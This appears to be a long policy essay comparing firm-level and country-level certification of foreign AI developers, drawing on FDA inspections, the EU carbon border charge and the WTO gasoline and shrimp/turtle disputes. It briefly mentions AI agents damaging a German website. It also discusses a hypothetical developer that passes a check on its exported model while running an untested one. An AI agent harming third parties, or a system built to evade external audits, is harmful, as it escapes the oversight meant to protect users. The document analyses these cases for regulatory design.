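When it announced the expansion, the FDA said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, despite the notice. That comparison seems to cover everything the agency inspects. But for drug plants alone, about 11% of inspections from 2018 to 2020 led to official action, both at home and abroad, though the rates in China and India were higher than in the United States. In 2025 the rate was 21.6% in the United States, 17.9% in India and 8.0% in China.

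We can't conclude that Chinese plants are now the safest, because the FDA picks plants for their risk and may pick differently in each country. Chinese plants may also have improved, or inspectors may still see less there than in the United States. The pilot should help separate these explanations, but it is too small to detect a modest effect. If 11% of announced visits led to official action, a comparison of 250 announced and 250 surprise visits would have an 80% chance of showing a clear difference only if about 20% of the surprise visits did.

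### Borrowing another country's inspectors

During the first phase in India, FDA investigators twice arrived to find another country's regulator already inspecting the plant. Reliance arrangements are meant to prevent this duplication. A 2012 law allows the FDA to recognise inspections by foreign regulators that it judges capable of meeting American requirements. The FDA has had such agreements in force with the EU since 2017, the United Kingdom since 2021 and Switzerland since 2023.

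Once a foreign inspectorate passes the FDA's assessment, the agency can read its report on a plant instead of making the trip. The FDA used about 100 such reports on plants in the regulators' own countries in fiscal 2019 and almost 200 in 2023. For 2025, its annual report lists 392 routine inspections recognised under the agreements, covering human and animal drugs. At $78,000 each, doing these inspections itself would have cost the FDA about $30 million. The agency's report on pharmaceutical quality gives only 61 for the same year, on a narrower count. The actual saving depends on how many of those plants the FDA would otherwise have visited.

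So an agency committed to checking firms one by one also judges countries, although only one part of each country's regime. A jurisdiction-level finding would admit every plant in Germany. Under a reliance arrangement, someone still inspects each plant, and a bad report from a German inspector can keep that plant's drugs out of the United States. But an inspector can still miss something. If Developer B's home regulator wrongly gave B a good report, an importer relying on that report would repeat the mistake.

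The FDA keeps the right to inspect foreign plants itself. It may do so when a confidential informant has raised an alarm, when it expects to end up in court, or when the foreign regulator's inspection didn't cover what the FDA needed. European regulators treat sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste as cosmetics, for example, while the FDA regulates them as drugs. The FDA can also ask a European regulator to inspect a plant, but that regulator may not have the staff to do it in time.

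Reports from regulators without such an agreement are less useful, because the FDA has to judge each one separately. One three-page report it received had too little detail to use. Sharing is imperfect even among regulators that work together closely. According to RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*, regulators that inspect makers of active ingredients share their inspection plans readily but have made only moderate progress on sharing reports, and their joint inspections fell by half from one reporting period to the next.

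The agreements mostly save trips to places that were already the easiest to visit. India and China have nearly 40% of the foreign plants, and the FDA has no such agreement with either. European regulators inspect plants there, but the FDA's use of reports from their inspections abroad fell from about 30 in 2021 to fewer than five in 2023, because the Europeans were also travelling less. Because the FDA makes fewer trips to Europe, a larger share of its foreign trips go to India and China, which officials say has made the job harder on investigators. AI importers could likewise find it easiest to rely on regulators in friendly countries, but still have to examine for themselves the developers that worry them most.

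### How many firms make it cheaper to judge the country

A simple calculation shows when an importer saves money by judging a country. Suppose that a country has n firms and that checking one costs c, so checking them all costs n × c. Judging the country's regime costs R. The importer then spot-checks a share s of the firms, which brings the total to R + s × n × c. The two totals are equal when

n = R / (c × (1 − s))

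If judging a regime costs ten times as much as checking a firm (R = 10 and c = 1) and the importer spot-checks a fifth of the firms (s = 0.2), the two approaches cost the same at 12.5 firms. With fewer firms, checking each one is cheaper.

| Firms in the country | Checking every firm | Judging the country, with spot checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 11 |
| 12 | 12 | 12.4 |
| 13 | 13 | 12.6 |
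| 77 (Swiss drug plants) | 77 | 25.4 |
| 592 (Indian drug plants) | 592 | 128.4 |

Assessing India's regulatory system would cost less than a quarter as much as inspecting its drug plants individually. The difference helps explain why the FDA wants reliance arrangements, and why an agency that inspects thousands of plants one by one leaves most unvisited in any given year.

The calculation assumes that the country passes. If it fails, the importer has spent R and must still either exclude every firm or check them all. If the importer would check them all and the country has a 50% chance of passing, the break-even line doubles to 25 firms. India has far more firms than that, so cost alone cannot explain why the FDA has no agreement with India. An agreement also requires an inspectorate that the FDA considers capable, and a country with many plants may not have one.

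The result also depends on R, whose value is invented. If assessing a foreign inspectorate cost $10 million and a visit cost $78,000, the threshold would be about 160 plants. India, China and Germany would be above it, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland below. But an agreement lasts for years, and each plant needs more than one visit in that time. Two visits per plant would lower the threshold to about 80.

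Frontier AI, by contrast, has few firms to inspect. The United States has perhaps five to ten frontier developers, and most other countries that build advanced models have only a few. Judging whole countries would still require a separate assessment of each one. With 15 developers spread over seven countries, checking every developer would cost 15 units, compared with 73 for judging every country and spot-checking a fifth of the developers.

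### What the count leaves out for AI

The count assumes that an importer does each check only once, but AI developers keep releasing models. Suppose that a finding about a country lasts two years and that the importer examines each developer every quarter. Each developer would then need eight examinations in that time, and the break-even point would fall from 12.5 firms to about 1.6. Judging the country would be cheaper for any country with two or more developers.

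However, later examinations should cost less than the first, especially if the importer certifies how a developer handles updates and then only samples its records. If each repeat cost a quarter as much as the first examination, the break-even point would be about 4.5 developers. That is close to the low estimate for the United States and probably above the number in most other countries. The formula may also understate the cost of assessing a country, since judging a regulator that oversees only one or two developers involves much of the work of checking them directly. Checking firms is therefore cheaper in countries with one or two developers, but it is doubtful that this holds in the United States unless repeat checks are very cheap.

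The limit may be staff rather than money. If an examination took six people two months, the EU's 36-person AI unit could complete 36 a year if it did nothing else. Examining ten developers every quarter would require 40. The FDA's experience suggests that a bigger budget would not close such a gap quickly, because inspectors take years to train and good ones can easily find other work. Most FDA investigators who left their posts stayed at the agency, but AI evaluators may leave for the developers they have been examining. The regulator would then lose skilled staff, and those who remained would have a reason not to offend a future employer.

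AI developers also have more to fear from an inspector than drug makers do. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model the same day, whereas a rival that stole a drug plant's production records would still need a factory, and in most countries a licence, before it could sell anything. The danger grows with the number of importers that send inspectors. If each visit had a 1% chance of leaking something valuable, a developer visited by 20 governments in a year would have an 18% chance of at least one leak. The developer bears this loss, so c doesn't include it. Leaving inspections to the home regulator, as Trager and colleagues proposed, would reduce the number of visitors, and so would a reliance arrangement among the importers.

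Some states may not let inspectors in. China, which wants to sell medicines to Americans, has admitted FDA investigators, though slowly. A government that regards its leading AI developer as a strategic asset might give up foreign sales rather than expose it to inspection. Inspectors then could not check that developer's practices at any price, however few developers the country had. Certifying the country's regime instead would not help much, since a state that keeps inspectors out of a laboratory is unlikely to open its regulator's files on it.

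The importer could still test products available at home. After contaminated medicines killed people, many of them children, in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan, the FDA tested more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products on the American market, from 120 sites, for the two toxic solvents responsible. It found none above the safety limit. An AI importer could likewise test each new release at home, but a product that passes is poor evidence of how carefully its maker will produce the next one.

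## How each choice changes the incentive to regulate

Foreign governments and developers will probably behave differently depending on which rule an importer adopts, because market access is worth money and each rule offers it in exchange for something different. Certifying countries rewards a government for passing and enforcing a law, while certifying firms rewards a developer for being careful, whatever its government does. Comparing the costs of inspection leaves out this difference, because it assumes the same behavior under either rule.

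### Three kinds of free-riding

A state free-rides when it leaves regulation to other countries. Its citizens are somewhat safer because foreign developers test their models, and its own developers avoid the expense of a demanding law. Developer A's home state is in this position if A, the careful firm, can get certified on its own.

An uncertified developer can free-ride by selling elsewhere. It gives up customers in the strict market, but it avoids the cost of precautions and can undercut more careful rivals in every other country.

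A certified developer can free-ride by meeting the standard for the model it exports while keeping unsafe practices for its other models. Developer C does this, gaining the strict market's customers and saving most of the money that careful work on its second model would cost.

A rule that discourages one of these may not affect the others. The home state could address them all, since its law can cover developers that never export and models that never leave the country. An importing country cannot pass that law, but its certification rules can strengthen or weaken the home state's incentive to do so.

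### What a government stands to gain

Suppose access to a strict market is worth 100 a year to a country's developers. One careful firm would earn 80 of this, and the others would share the other 20. A proper AI law would cost the country 50 a year, including the regulator's budget and the burden on firms.

If the importer certifies only countries, the government gets 50 (100 minus the cost of the law) if it regulates and nothing if it doesn't, so it regulates. If the importer will certify the careful firm alone, the country gets 80 without any law. A law would add the other 20 by forcing the remaining developers up to the standard, but it would cost 50, so the government does better not to regulate.

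Firm-level certification also changes who lobbies for a law. If the importer certifies only countries, Developer A has a strong reason to campaign for regulation at home, and it may be the only company there that does. Once A has its own certificate, it might oppose a law that would help its domestic rivals enter the same market, or welcome one that would make careless rivals pay for precautions it already takes.

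The argument fails if regulating costs 150 instead of 50. The state then never regulates, because even full access is worth only 100, so certifying only countries shuts out the careful firm without getting the state to regulate.

| Cost of the law | Country's gain with a law | Gain without a law, country rule | Gain without a law, firm rule | When the state regulates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
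| 10 | 90 | 0 | 80 | Under either rule |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 80 | Only under the country rule |
| 150 | −50 | 0 | 80 | Never |

More generally, let V be the value of access, F the part that careful firms can get for themselves and C the cost of the law. Under the country rule, a state regulates if V > C. Under the firm rule, it regulates if V − F > C. The choice of rule therefore changes the state's decision only when

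V − F < C < V

In the example, this means a cost between 20 and 100. An importer will rarely know the cost. If it were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, 10% of such states would regulate under either rule and 40% only under the country rule. The other 50% would never regulate, and there the country rule would shut out a careful firm without leading the state to regulate, and would remove that firm's commercial reason to stay careful.

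Several of the example's assumptions affect the result:

- A law may benefit the state's own citizens. If it prevented harm worth 35 a year at home, the state would regulate under the firm rule too, since 20 + 35 is more than 50.
- The other developers might meet the standard without a law. The government would then gain no extra access by regulating, but the importer would have less need for it to regulate.
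- A government may not value a company's profits as its own. If it counted only the tax, say a quarter of the 100, it would refuse to spend 50 under either rule.
- The government may fake it. A law that nobody enforces might cost only 10. If the importer mistook it for a real one more than 60% of the time, the fake would be the better bet for the government.

That last possibility is a serious weakness of the country rule. In the money-laundering evaluations, far more countries had satisfactory laws than effective supervision, which suggests that many governments will pass AI laws without supervising developers effectively.

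The incentive to regulate also depends on the size of the market. If five importers each offered access worth 20, none of them alone could persuade the state to spend 50 on a law. Three acting together could, because they would offer 60. This is one reason Trager and colleagues wanted to make enforcement a condition of certification.

### Rules on practices and rules on policies

Howse, a trade lawyer, described a similar dilemma for environmental rules in *The Appellate Body Rulings in the Shrimp/Turtle Case* (2002). If an importer sets conditions on how foreign producers work, only those producing for export have a reason to change. A fishing fleet that sells its whole catch at home can ignore the rule. If the importer instead sets conditions on the foreign government's policies, that government may accept losing the exports. Trade then shrinks, and the environment may hardly benefit.

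A firm-level certificate gives an AI developer that sells only in its home country no incentive to meet the standard, however dangerous its models are. A country-level finding could lead the government to pass a law that covers that developer, but only if it thinks access to foreign customers is worth the trouble. A government that sees AI as a matter of national power may not think so.

Howse adds that a trade restriction can do some good even if the other government never changes its policy. When a country stops importing tuna caught in ways that kill dolphins, fishermen will catch slightly less of it, and fewer dolphins will die. This effect is probably weaker for AI, because a developer that loses one market can keep selling its existing model everywhere else. The lost revenue might leave it with less money to train its next model, depending on how much it was earning in the lost market.

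### How a charge on firms can influence governments

CBAM is meant to encourage foreign governments to tax carbon, even though it can charge for each factory's own emissions. There is some evidence about how well that encouragement could work.

*The Global Effects of Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanisms* (Clausing, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) simulates the world markets for aluminium and steel. It uses data on the output, capacity, costs and emissions of 163 aluminium smelters and 892 steel mills, nearly all of the world's producers. In the model, each plant sets its output and sells wherever it earns more after carbon charges. The simulation compares a European carbon tax of $100 a tonne with and without a border charge, assuming that nobody else taxes carbon.

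| Effect of the European tax | Without a border charge | With a border charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions in Europe (million tonnes) | −24.8 | −24.0 |
| Emissions elsewhere (million tonnes) | +7.7 | +5.6 |
| World emissions (million tonnes) | −17.1 | −18.5 |
| Metal prices in Europe | +0.41% | +1.22% |
| Metal prices elsewhere | +0.41% | +0.33% |

The border charge cuts leakage, the rise in emissions elsewhere, by 28%. In their April 2025 version, Clausing and colleagues estimated a cut of roughly a third, using somewhat different assumptions, including that plants become cleaner when they face a carbon tax.

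Much of the effect comes from high-emission plants outside Europe avoiding the charge by selling in countries without one. The extra supply lowers prices there, which makes production slightly less profitable for everyone in those countries. Most of the high-emission plants still keep running, much as an uncertified AI developer could keep selling elsewhere.

The border charge influences governments partly by crediting exporters for carbon taxes they have already paid at home. Suppose producing a country's exports to Europe emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide and Europe's tax is $100 a tonne.

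| Home carbon tax per tonne | Home government collects | Europe collects | Exporters pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $30 | $30 million | $70 million | $100 million |
| $100 | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

Exporters pay the same whether or not their home government taxes carbon, so the government can raise money on these exports without making its companies worse off. If it doesn't tax carbon, Europe collects the money instead.

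A government could also try to collect this money without regulating anything else. The International Growth Centre's *Rethinking the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* points out that governments can tax their export sectors without opposition, because the firms pay either way. A tax only on goods bound for Europe would raise revenue but leave emissions from domestic sales untouched. When Clausing and colleagues revised their paper in August 2025, the EU had not decided whether a foreign carbon price must cover all production to earn the credit.

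The border charge also reduces what other countries gain by not regulating. When Europe taxes only its own producers, unregulated foreign producers take some of their customers, and a charge on imports reverses part of that gain.

These incentives are still too weak for China, however. In the simulation, joining Europe in taxing carbon costs China $19.7 billion a year if neither has a border charge and $18.2 billion if both do. If only Europe has a border charge, China loses $20.1 billion, because foreign plants divert dirty metal from Europe to China. China would benefit overall only if it valued the reduction in emissions at more than $58 a tonne.

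Most other countries would not gain from joining either. The April version found an exception for aluminium in lower-income countries, which would gain up to $1 billion if they and the rest of the world joined Europe in taxing carbon.

These are simulated results for two metals, and the model lets plants switch customers at no cost, which probably overstates how much they would do so. But some governments have responded in practice. In 2021, Turkey's chief climate negotiator called CBAM "a very big threat" because 48% of Turkish exports went to the EU (Wolfram and Clausing, 2023). He said Turkey would introduce a carbon price to avoid the charge. In March 2025, China announced that its emissions trading scheme would cover aluminium, cement and steel. *How Carbon Border Adjustments Might Drive Global Climate Policy Momentum* (Clausing, Elkerbout and colleagues) found that countries around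 the world had increased their use of carbon pricing as the EU introduced its border charge, though some may have had other reasons.

The carbon evidence shows that a measure aimed at firms can still push governments to regulate, but AI certification would lack the main incentive, because an importer that admits or excludes developers collects no tax that their home government could keep for itself. The importer could waive its audit fee for developers that a competent regulator has already checked, but the fee would be small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. The effect on competition carries over better. If an importer makes its own developers take expensive precautions, requiring the same of foreign developers stops them from profiting by skipping those precautions, at least in that market.

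### Clean exports from a dirty company

Reshuffling weakens the incentives further. A steel company with one clean mill and one dirty mill can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the dirty steel at home. Its European customers pay a lower carbon charge, and total emissions stay the same.

According to Sandbag, CBAM could collect €11.3 billion a year if exporters kept trading as usual. Reshuffling could reduce this to €7.3 billion, and carbon pricing by exporters' governments could reduce it further, to €7.0 billion. Exporters could therefore get most of the saving by changing where they send their goods, without help from their governments. The stronger reason for a government to price carbon is to keep the revenue. Sandbag also warns, in *The EU CBAM a two way street to climate integrity* (2025), that reshuffling is a poor long-term strategy because the EU may change the rules to make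 it less profitable.

Vriz, Taschini and colleagues (2026), in *Early signs that the EU carbon border adjustment mechanism is reshaping EU–India steel trade*, linked the export records of Indian steel firms to independent estimates of their emissions. During CBAM's reporting phase, before anyone had to pay, high-emission firms cut their sales to the EU significantly while low-emission firms maintained theirs. Vriz and colleagues consider this shift consistent with EU policy because it creates opportunities for cleaner producers. But lower sales to the EU do not necessarily mean lower emissions, because a mill can sell the same steel elsewhere.

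Judging whole countries reduces the incentive to reshuffle. When Clausing and colleagues based the border charge on each country's average emissions instead of each plant's own, world emissions fell by 19.5 million tonnes rather than 18.5 million, at almost the same cost per tonne. The average is less accurate, but a clean plant has less to gain by switching its sales to Europe and a dirty plant has less reason to leave. A single world average was too crude and raised the cost of cutting one more tonne from $131 to $170.

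Firm-level charges did better in the simulation by Böhringer, Bye and colleagues, but that simulation let firms become cleaner, whereas Clausing and colleagues kept each plant's emissions per tonne fixed in this comparison. So firm-level charges look better if firms respond by improving, and country averages look better if firms mostly respond by rearranging their sales. An AI importer would need to know whether developers would mostly improve or mostly rearrange their sales.

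The EU has considered combining the two kinds of evidence. The Council of the EU's June negotiating position, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Regulation (EU) 2023/956* (2026), defines "harmful resource shuffling". A company does this if it controls several production sites, deliberately exports the cleanest goods to the EU, has no serious plan to clean up the rest, and faces no carbon price comparable to the EU's. The Commission would identify products and countries where this was likely, partly based on how much emissions vary within the country. Importers of those goods would have to show that no such shuffling had occurred or pay based on default values. A provisional deal followed in December, so the final rules may differ.

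The last part of the definition gives governments a reason to price carbon. Under the draft, a company that faces a comparable carbon price at home is not engaged in harmful reshuffling, even if it sends all its cleanest steel to Europe. A government that sets such a price therefore spares its exporters from having to prove that they aren't engaged in harmful reshuffling.

### Developer C's two models

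Reshuffling is easier for Developer C than for a steel company in one respect. A clean mill can produce only so much steel, so a company that wants to supply all of Europe may have to build another. Developer C needs to make only one model safe, because with enough computing power it can serve every customer in the strict market with copies of that model. It can leave its second model as it is.

The low cost of copying also gives C a reason not to reshuffle. A steel company keeps its dirty mill running because it has already paid for the mill and a cleaner one would be expensive. But C could sell its safer model at home at almost no extra cost. It would keep the second model only if that model had an advantage, such as doing things the safer one refuses to do, costing less to run, or reaching customers months earlier because C skipped the tests.

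Whether the importer admits C depends on whether it certifies the model, the developer or the country. An importer that tests only the exported model will admit C and learn nothing about C's other model. An audit of the whole developer could catch C, provided that it covers every model the company trains or uses and the auditor can find them all. An importer that judges only the country will admit C if the home state's regime passes. Certifying the country protects people from C's other model only if the home law covers that model and is enforced.

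Carbon regulators can observe foreign producers from outside more easily than AI regulators can. Climate TRACE, which supplied the steel data for Clausing and colleagues, uses satellites to estimate production and emissions, including at mills that have never exported to Europe. Satellite images may show a large data center, but not which model is running inside or whether anyone has tested it. An importer that wanted to copy the EU draft could ask C to list its models and show how it tests each one, but would still need an auditor to check that the list was complete.

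### Where the harm falls

How much the importer should worry about C's second model depends on where the model could do harm. Some harm stays where the developer sells the model. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, the victims are mostly its users and the people they care for. If a bank uses a model that wrongly rejects loan applications, the victims are the bank's customers. Keeping a bad model out of the market prevents most of this harm, although some people will still use it through a foreign account.

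Other harm crosses borders regardless of who has market access. A criminal can buy access in one country and defraud people in another. A terrorist can get help with a biological weapon anywhere the model is available, and the disease can spread to other countries. Anyone who steals a model's weights can sell the model without permission. OpenAI's agents damaged a German website, and they could have done so whether or not its owner was an OpenAI customer.

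Medicines resemble the chatbot in this respect, because the FDA can protect American patients from a contaminated drug by stopping it at the border, even if the factory keeps selling it elsewhere. Carbon resembles the weapon, because Europe cannot protect itself from climate change by refusing dirty steel if the mill sells the steel to another country.

Suppose C's activities cause the importing country 100 units of expected harm a year. Suppose also that any certificate halves the harm from whatever it covers, and that exclusion prevents all the harm from local sales but changes nothing else about C.

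| Importer's choice | Harm left if 90 of the 100 come from local sales | Harm left if 30 of the 100 come from local sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admit C without conditions | 100 | 100 |
| Exclude C | 10 | 70 |
| Certify only the exported model | 55 | 85 |
| Certify the whole developer | 50 | 50 |

If most of the harm is local, excluding C protects the importer best, though the importer's citizens can't use the product. Certifying only the exported model does nearly as much good as certifying the whole developer and is probably cheaper. If most of the harm crosses borders, certifying the exported model removes only 15 units of harm, and even excluding C leaves 70. The importer is then safer if it admits C and uses access to make the whole company more careful.

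These numbers are invented, and a certificate for the whole developer might reduce some kinds of harm much less than others. But they are a reason for an importer to decide which harms it fears most before it decides what to certify. If it mainly fears bad medical advice, it has little need for C's home state to regulate, and it loses little by taking pressure off that state. If it mainly fears biological weapons or stolen weights, it also has to worry about developers that never apply for a certificate because they sell only at home, and only their own government can bind those developers by law.

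An importer needs a lot of leverage to influence a foreign government. Europe buys about a tenth of the world's aluminium and steel. In the simulation by Clausing and colleagues, its carbon tax and border charge cut world emissions by 18 million tonnes. When China joins, the two cover 70% of aluminium consumption and 60% of steel, and the cut rises to 333 million tonnes. A coalition of AI importers would have trouble reaching that scale without the United States and China, which are home to many of the developers that the other countries most want regulated.

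## Fairness to careful firms in weakly regulated countries

An importer too small to influence foreign governments can still decide how fairly it treats foreign companies. If it judges only countries, it will bar Developer A because A's government has no adequate AI law, even though A is a careful firm that might well meet the importer's standard.

A's complaint is that the importer bars it for something its government failed to do, and gives it no chance to show that its own conduct is good enough. A cannot expect the importer to take its word that its models are safe, just as a good driver without a licence cannot expect to be allowed on the road. But the driver can take a test, and a rule that judges only countries offers A no equivalent.

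### The argument step by step

The argument has three premises:

1. If two developers behave alike in every way that matters for safety, an importer should treat them alike.
2. A behaves as well as the careful developers that the importer admits from certified countries.
3. A cannot change its government's laws.

If all three are true, an importer that admits those developers and bars A treats A unfairly.

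Most people would agree that like conduct deserves like treatment, but they may disagree about what counts as alike. An importer that looks only at how developers behave today will see no difference between A and a careful developer in a strong-regime state. But new managers could make either developer careless, and only the second developer's government could stop it. A therefore poses a greater risk, which could justify auditing it more often, but barring it altogether would need a further argument.

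The importer cannot simply assume that A behaves well enough. Until someone checks, A looks the same as a careless neighbour that makes the same claims. During an epidemic, a government without a medical test might hold every traveller from an affected city, healthy or not. Once it has a cheap and reliable test, it can hardly justify holding a traveller who tests negative. A's complaint likewise becomes stronger as audits improve. It is already fairly strong on the behaviour of a released model, which outsiders can test, but weaker on security and in-house use. If A's government forbids audits, A's complaint is mostly against its own government.

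A's influence over its country's laws depends on what kind of company it is. A start-up in a large country has almost none. A national champion may have helped write the weak law, and a developer that lobbied against regulation at home has little standing to complain about the result abroad. A could also move to a certified country, but it would have to persuade its staff to go, and its government might try to stop it.

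The importer might answer that it is protecting its public, and that it doesn't matter whose fault the weak law is. This is a good answer if the importer only wants to keep dangerous products out, but a worse one if it also wants to push A's government into regulating, because the importer is then deliberately using A's losses to pressure someone else.

### What the importer can say in reply

A's home state is arguably free-riding, since it taxes A's foreign sales without paying for a regulator, but barring A is a poorly aimed way to recover that gain. If A would earn 80 abroad and pay a quarter of it in tax, exclusion costs the government 20 and A 60, so three-quarters of the loss falls on the firm that did what the importer wanted.

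The same favourable audit report is also weaker evidence about A than about a developer in a strong-regime state, where a regulator can return at any time and prosecute people who lie. The importer can partly compensate by asking A for more evidence, but A's government would still be unable to order it to stop.

The importer's own developers have a fairness complaint too. Suppose a domestic developer and A each spend €10 million a year on precautions, and the domestic developer spends another €3 million reporting to its regulator. If A's certificate costs €1 million, A has a €2 million advantage for the same level of safety. The importer could remove this advantage by putting the same reporting duties on A, so the complaint doesn't justify barring A. Developer B, the careless firm in a strong-regime state, may have a larger advantage because it skimps on precautions.

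### Gasoline and the refiners' own records

Governments made several of these arguments in two disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO), where members can challenge each other's import rules. Both disputes arose under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods and requires governments to treat imports no worse than similar domestic products. Article XX allows exceptions for purposes such as conserving exhaustible natural resources, but governments may not apply them in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail.

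The gasoline dispute began with an American rule against air pollution. From January 1995, some features of gasoline had to be no worse than in 1990. Most American refiners could use their own 1990 gasoline as the baseline. If a refiner's records were incomplete, it could estimate the baseline from its ingredients or from later production. Importers could use their own baseline only if they had complete 1990 records, and few did. The rest had to meet a fixed baseline that represented average American gasoline in 1990.

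Suppose the average was a pollution score of 100. An American refinery that scored 120 in 1990 could keep selling gasoline at 120. An importer could bring in chemically identical gasoline from a Venezuelan refinery, but would have to match each tonne with another at 80 to meet the average. Foreign refineries with good records of their own could use them only if the importer owned the refinery and had brought at least 75% of the refinery's 1990 output into the United States.

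Venezuela and Brazil complained, and Norway supported them. Norway told the panel that its state oil company had built a refinery at Mongstad partly to supply the United States. The refinery sold about 350,000 tons of gasoline there in 1990 and none after December 1994.

The United States defended the rule partly by arguing that foreign baselines were too hard to check. Its officials would have to verify records abroad, where they had no power to enforce American law. Importers would be tempted to name whichever refinery had the most generous baseline, and gasoline from different refineries is hard to tell apart once mixed.

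The WTO panel was not persuaded. In cases about unfairly cheap imports, it noted, American officials already used foreign companies' own data, and turned to other information only when a company supplied none or they could not verify it. The panel said they could do the same with gasoline. In April 1996 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, agreed. It accepted that the rule helped conserve clean air, but found that the United States had discriminated unjustifiably. American officials had not seriously explored cooperation with the governments of Venezuela and Brazil, and they had considered what the fixed baseline would cost American refiners but not foreign ones. Although Congress had denied funding, the Appellate Body held the United States responsible for the actions of its legislature as well as its executive.

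This gives A only limited help, because the American rule was not based on an assessment of any country's regulation and hurt a refinery in Norway as much as one in Venezuela. A can take a narrower principle from the case, that an importing country that checks its own firms individually cannot refuse to check foreign ones just because that is harder. It has to try first, including by asking the foreign government for help. If A's government refuses, the importing country has a better excuse than the United States had.

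The United States let foreign refiners prove their own figures under stricter conditions. The Environmental Protection Agency announced that any foreign refiner could apply for an individual baseline if it met the same standards as an American refiner and also accepted rules on tracking its gasoline to the border, monitoring and enforcement (EPA 1997). A US court later upheld these conditions as reasonable (*George E. Warren Corp. v. EPA*, Environmental Law Reporter). Equal treatment therefore did not have to mean identical paperwork, and an AI importer could fairly ask more of A than of a developer whose regulator it can contact directly.

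Letting foreign refiners choose their baseline created the problem the EU later had with its carbon defaults, because firms pick whichever figure benefits them. American refiners had to use their own baselines, but EIA's *Reformulated Gasoline Foreign Refinery Rules* (1999), a note from the US government's energy statistics agency, explains that this was optional for foreign refiners. A refinery that scored 120 in 1990 would want its own baseline, while one that scored 80 would prefer the fixed baseline of 100, which let it get dirtier. If every refiner chose the baseline that suited it, imported gasoline could become dirtier on average than in 1990. The EPA therefore monitored the average quality of imports and could tighten the baseline for refiners without their own if quality fell below a benchmark.

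### Shrimp from the wrong country

The shrimp dispute is closer to A's situation, because the American rule did judge foreign governments. Sea turtles drown if a shrimp net holds them underwater for too long. A turtle excluder device, usually a metal grid with an escape hatch, lets shrimp into the end of the net and turtles out. American regulations have generally required the devices since 1987 where boats and turtles share waters. In 1989 Congress passed Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught with technology that may harm sea turtles. It exempted countries that the US government certified, either because their rules were comparable to American ones or because their fishing posed no threat to turtles.

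India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO. The resulting decision, the Appellate Body's *United States* (1998), accepted turtle conservation as a legitimate reason for restricting trade but found that the United States had applied its law unfairly. One of its objections, almost identical to A's complaint, was that American officials were turning away shrimp caught with the same methods American boats used, solely because it came from the waters of an uncertified country. The Appellate Body found this hard to reconcile with a policy of protecting turtles. It suspected that the Americans were more interested in getting other governments to copy their rules than in conservation.

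The other objections were about how the United States treated governments:

- It required essentially the same programme everywhere, without asking whether that programme suited local conditions.
- It negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained.
- Fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean had three years to adopt the devices, while everyone else had four months.
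- It gave the Caribbean group far more help with the technology.
- An applicant country had no formal hearing. If it failed, it received no notice, no written reasons and no way to appeal.

The Appellate Body found unjustifiable discrimination because of the combined effect of several of these faults, so the case does not show that barring turtle-safe shrimp would have been unlawful by itself.

The United States kept Section 609 but issued new guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify with a programme "comparable in effectiveness" to the American one, even if it did not require the devices. Pakistan, for example, qualified by combining the devices with a ban on some trawling. If a country seemed likely to fail, American officials would explain why, suggest improvements and invite it to send more information.

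Turtle-safe shrimp could also enter from uncertified countries. According to the WTO panel that reviewed the new scheme, the United States admitted shrimp from northern Brazil although boats in the south did not use the devices, and from Australia's northern prawn fishery although other Australian fisheries lacked them. An AI importer could likewise judge part of a country, rather than a single firm or the whole country. California has its own frontier AI law, so an importer that found American federal law inadequate could still give developers there some credit for being subject to state law.

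Exporters using this route still depended on their governments, because both the exporter and an official of the exporting country had to attest that the shipment was turtle-safe. A careful fishing company was shut out if its government refused to sign, and A could be too if an AI importer copied the requirement.

### The fight in American courts

While the WTO was hearing the case, American officials and judges were still arguing about whether the law applied to countries or shipments. In *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans*, Judge Clevenger (2002) recounts more than a decade of changes.

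| Date | Decision | Could turtle-safe trawled shrimp enter from an uncertified country? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | First guidelines, covering only the wider Caribbean | Not from the countries covered |
| April 1996 | New guidelines, covering the world | Yes |
| October 1996 | The Court of International Trade rules that the law applies to countries | No |
| August 1998 | New guidelines, after an appeals court sets aside the 1996 ruling | Yes |
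| July 1999 | Guidelines with more flexible country certification | Yes |
| July 2000 | The trade court finds entry by shipment unlawful but does not order a halt | Yes |
| 2002 | The appeals court upholds entry by shipment | Yes |

A company that bought the devices in the spring of 1996 so that it could sell to Americans would have lost that market in the autumn through no fault of its own. Careful firms, including AI developers deciding whether to pay for an audit, need rules that stay in place long enough for them to recover the cost of compliance.

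Environmental groups brought the lawsuits because they wanted the ban to cover whole countries, but in 2002 the appeals court ruled against them. Clevenger, writing for the majority, relied mainly on the wording of the law, which banned shrimp "which have been harvested" harmfully and did not mention shrimp from countries with harmful practices. The groups pointed out that the same law directed officials to negotiate with nations and certify them. Clevenger answered that the law referred to nations because officials negotiate with them, but the imports it restricted were shrimp.

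The majority also concluded that Congress had mostly wanted to protect American shrimpers. The senators who promoted the law came from states on the Gulf of Mexico and had long opposed the devices, which they thought reduced the catch. They wanted foreign competitors to use the devices if American boats had to. The majority considered it enough that every boat supplying the American market had to meet the requirement, whatever other boats in the same country did.

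Judge Newman dissented in *Turtle Island Restoration Network v. Evans*, arguing that Congress had wanted to protect turtles worldwide and that the United States could not do this through its own boats, which caught only 8% of the world's shrimp. A turtle that escaped from one net might drown in the next. She quoted a 1998 letter in which the head of the National Marine Fisheries Service warned that admitting individual shipments would weaken governments' incentive to adopt national programmes, and that some might abandon the ones they had.

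A rough calculation shows how both sides could be partly right about the turtles. According to figures Newman cites, the devices release 97% of the turtles that trawls catch. Suppose that a turtle swims into two nets in a season and that any turtle caught in a net without a device drowns.

| Boats with devices | Chance the turtle survives two nets |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0% |
| Half | 24% |
| All | 94% |

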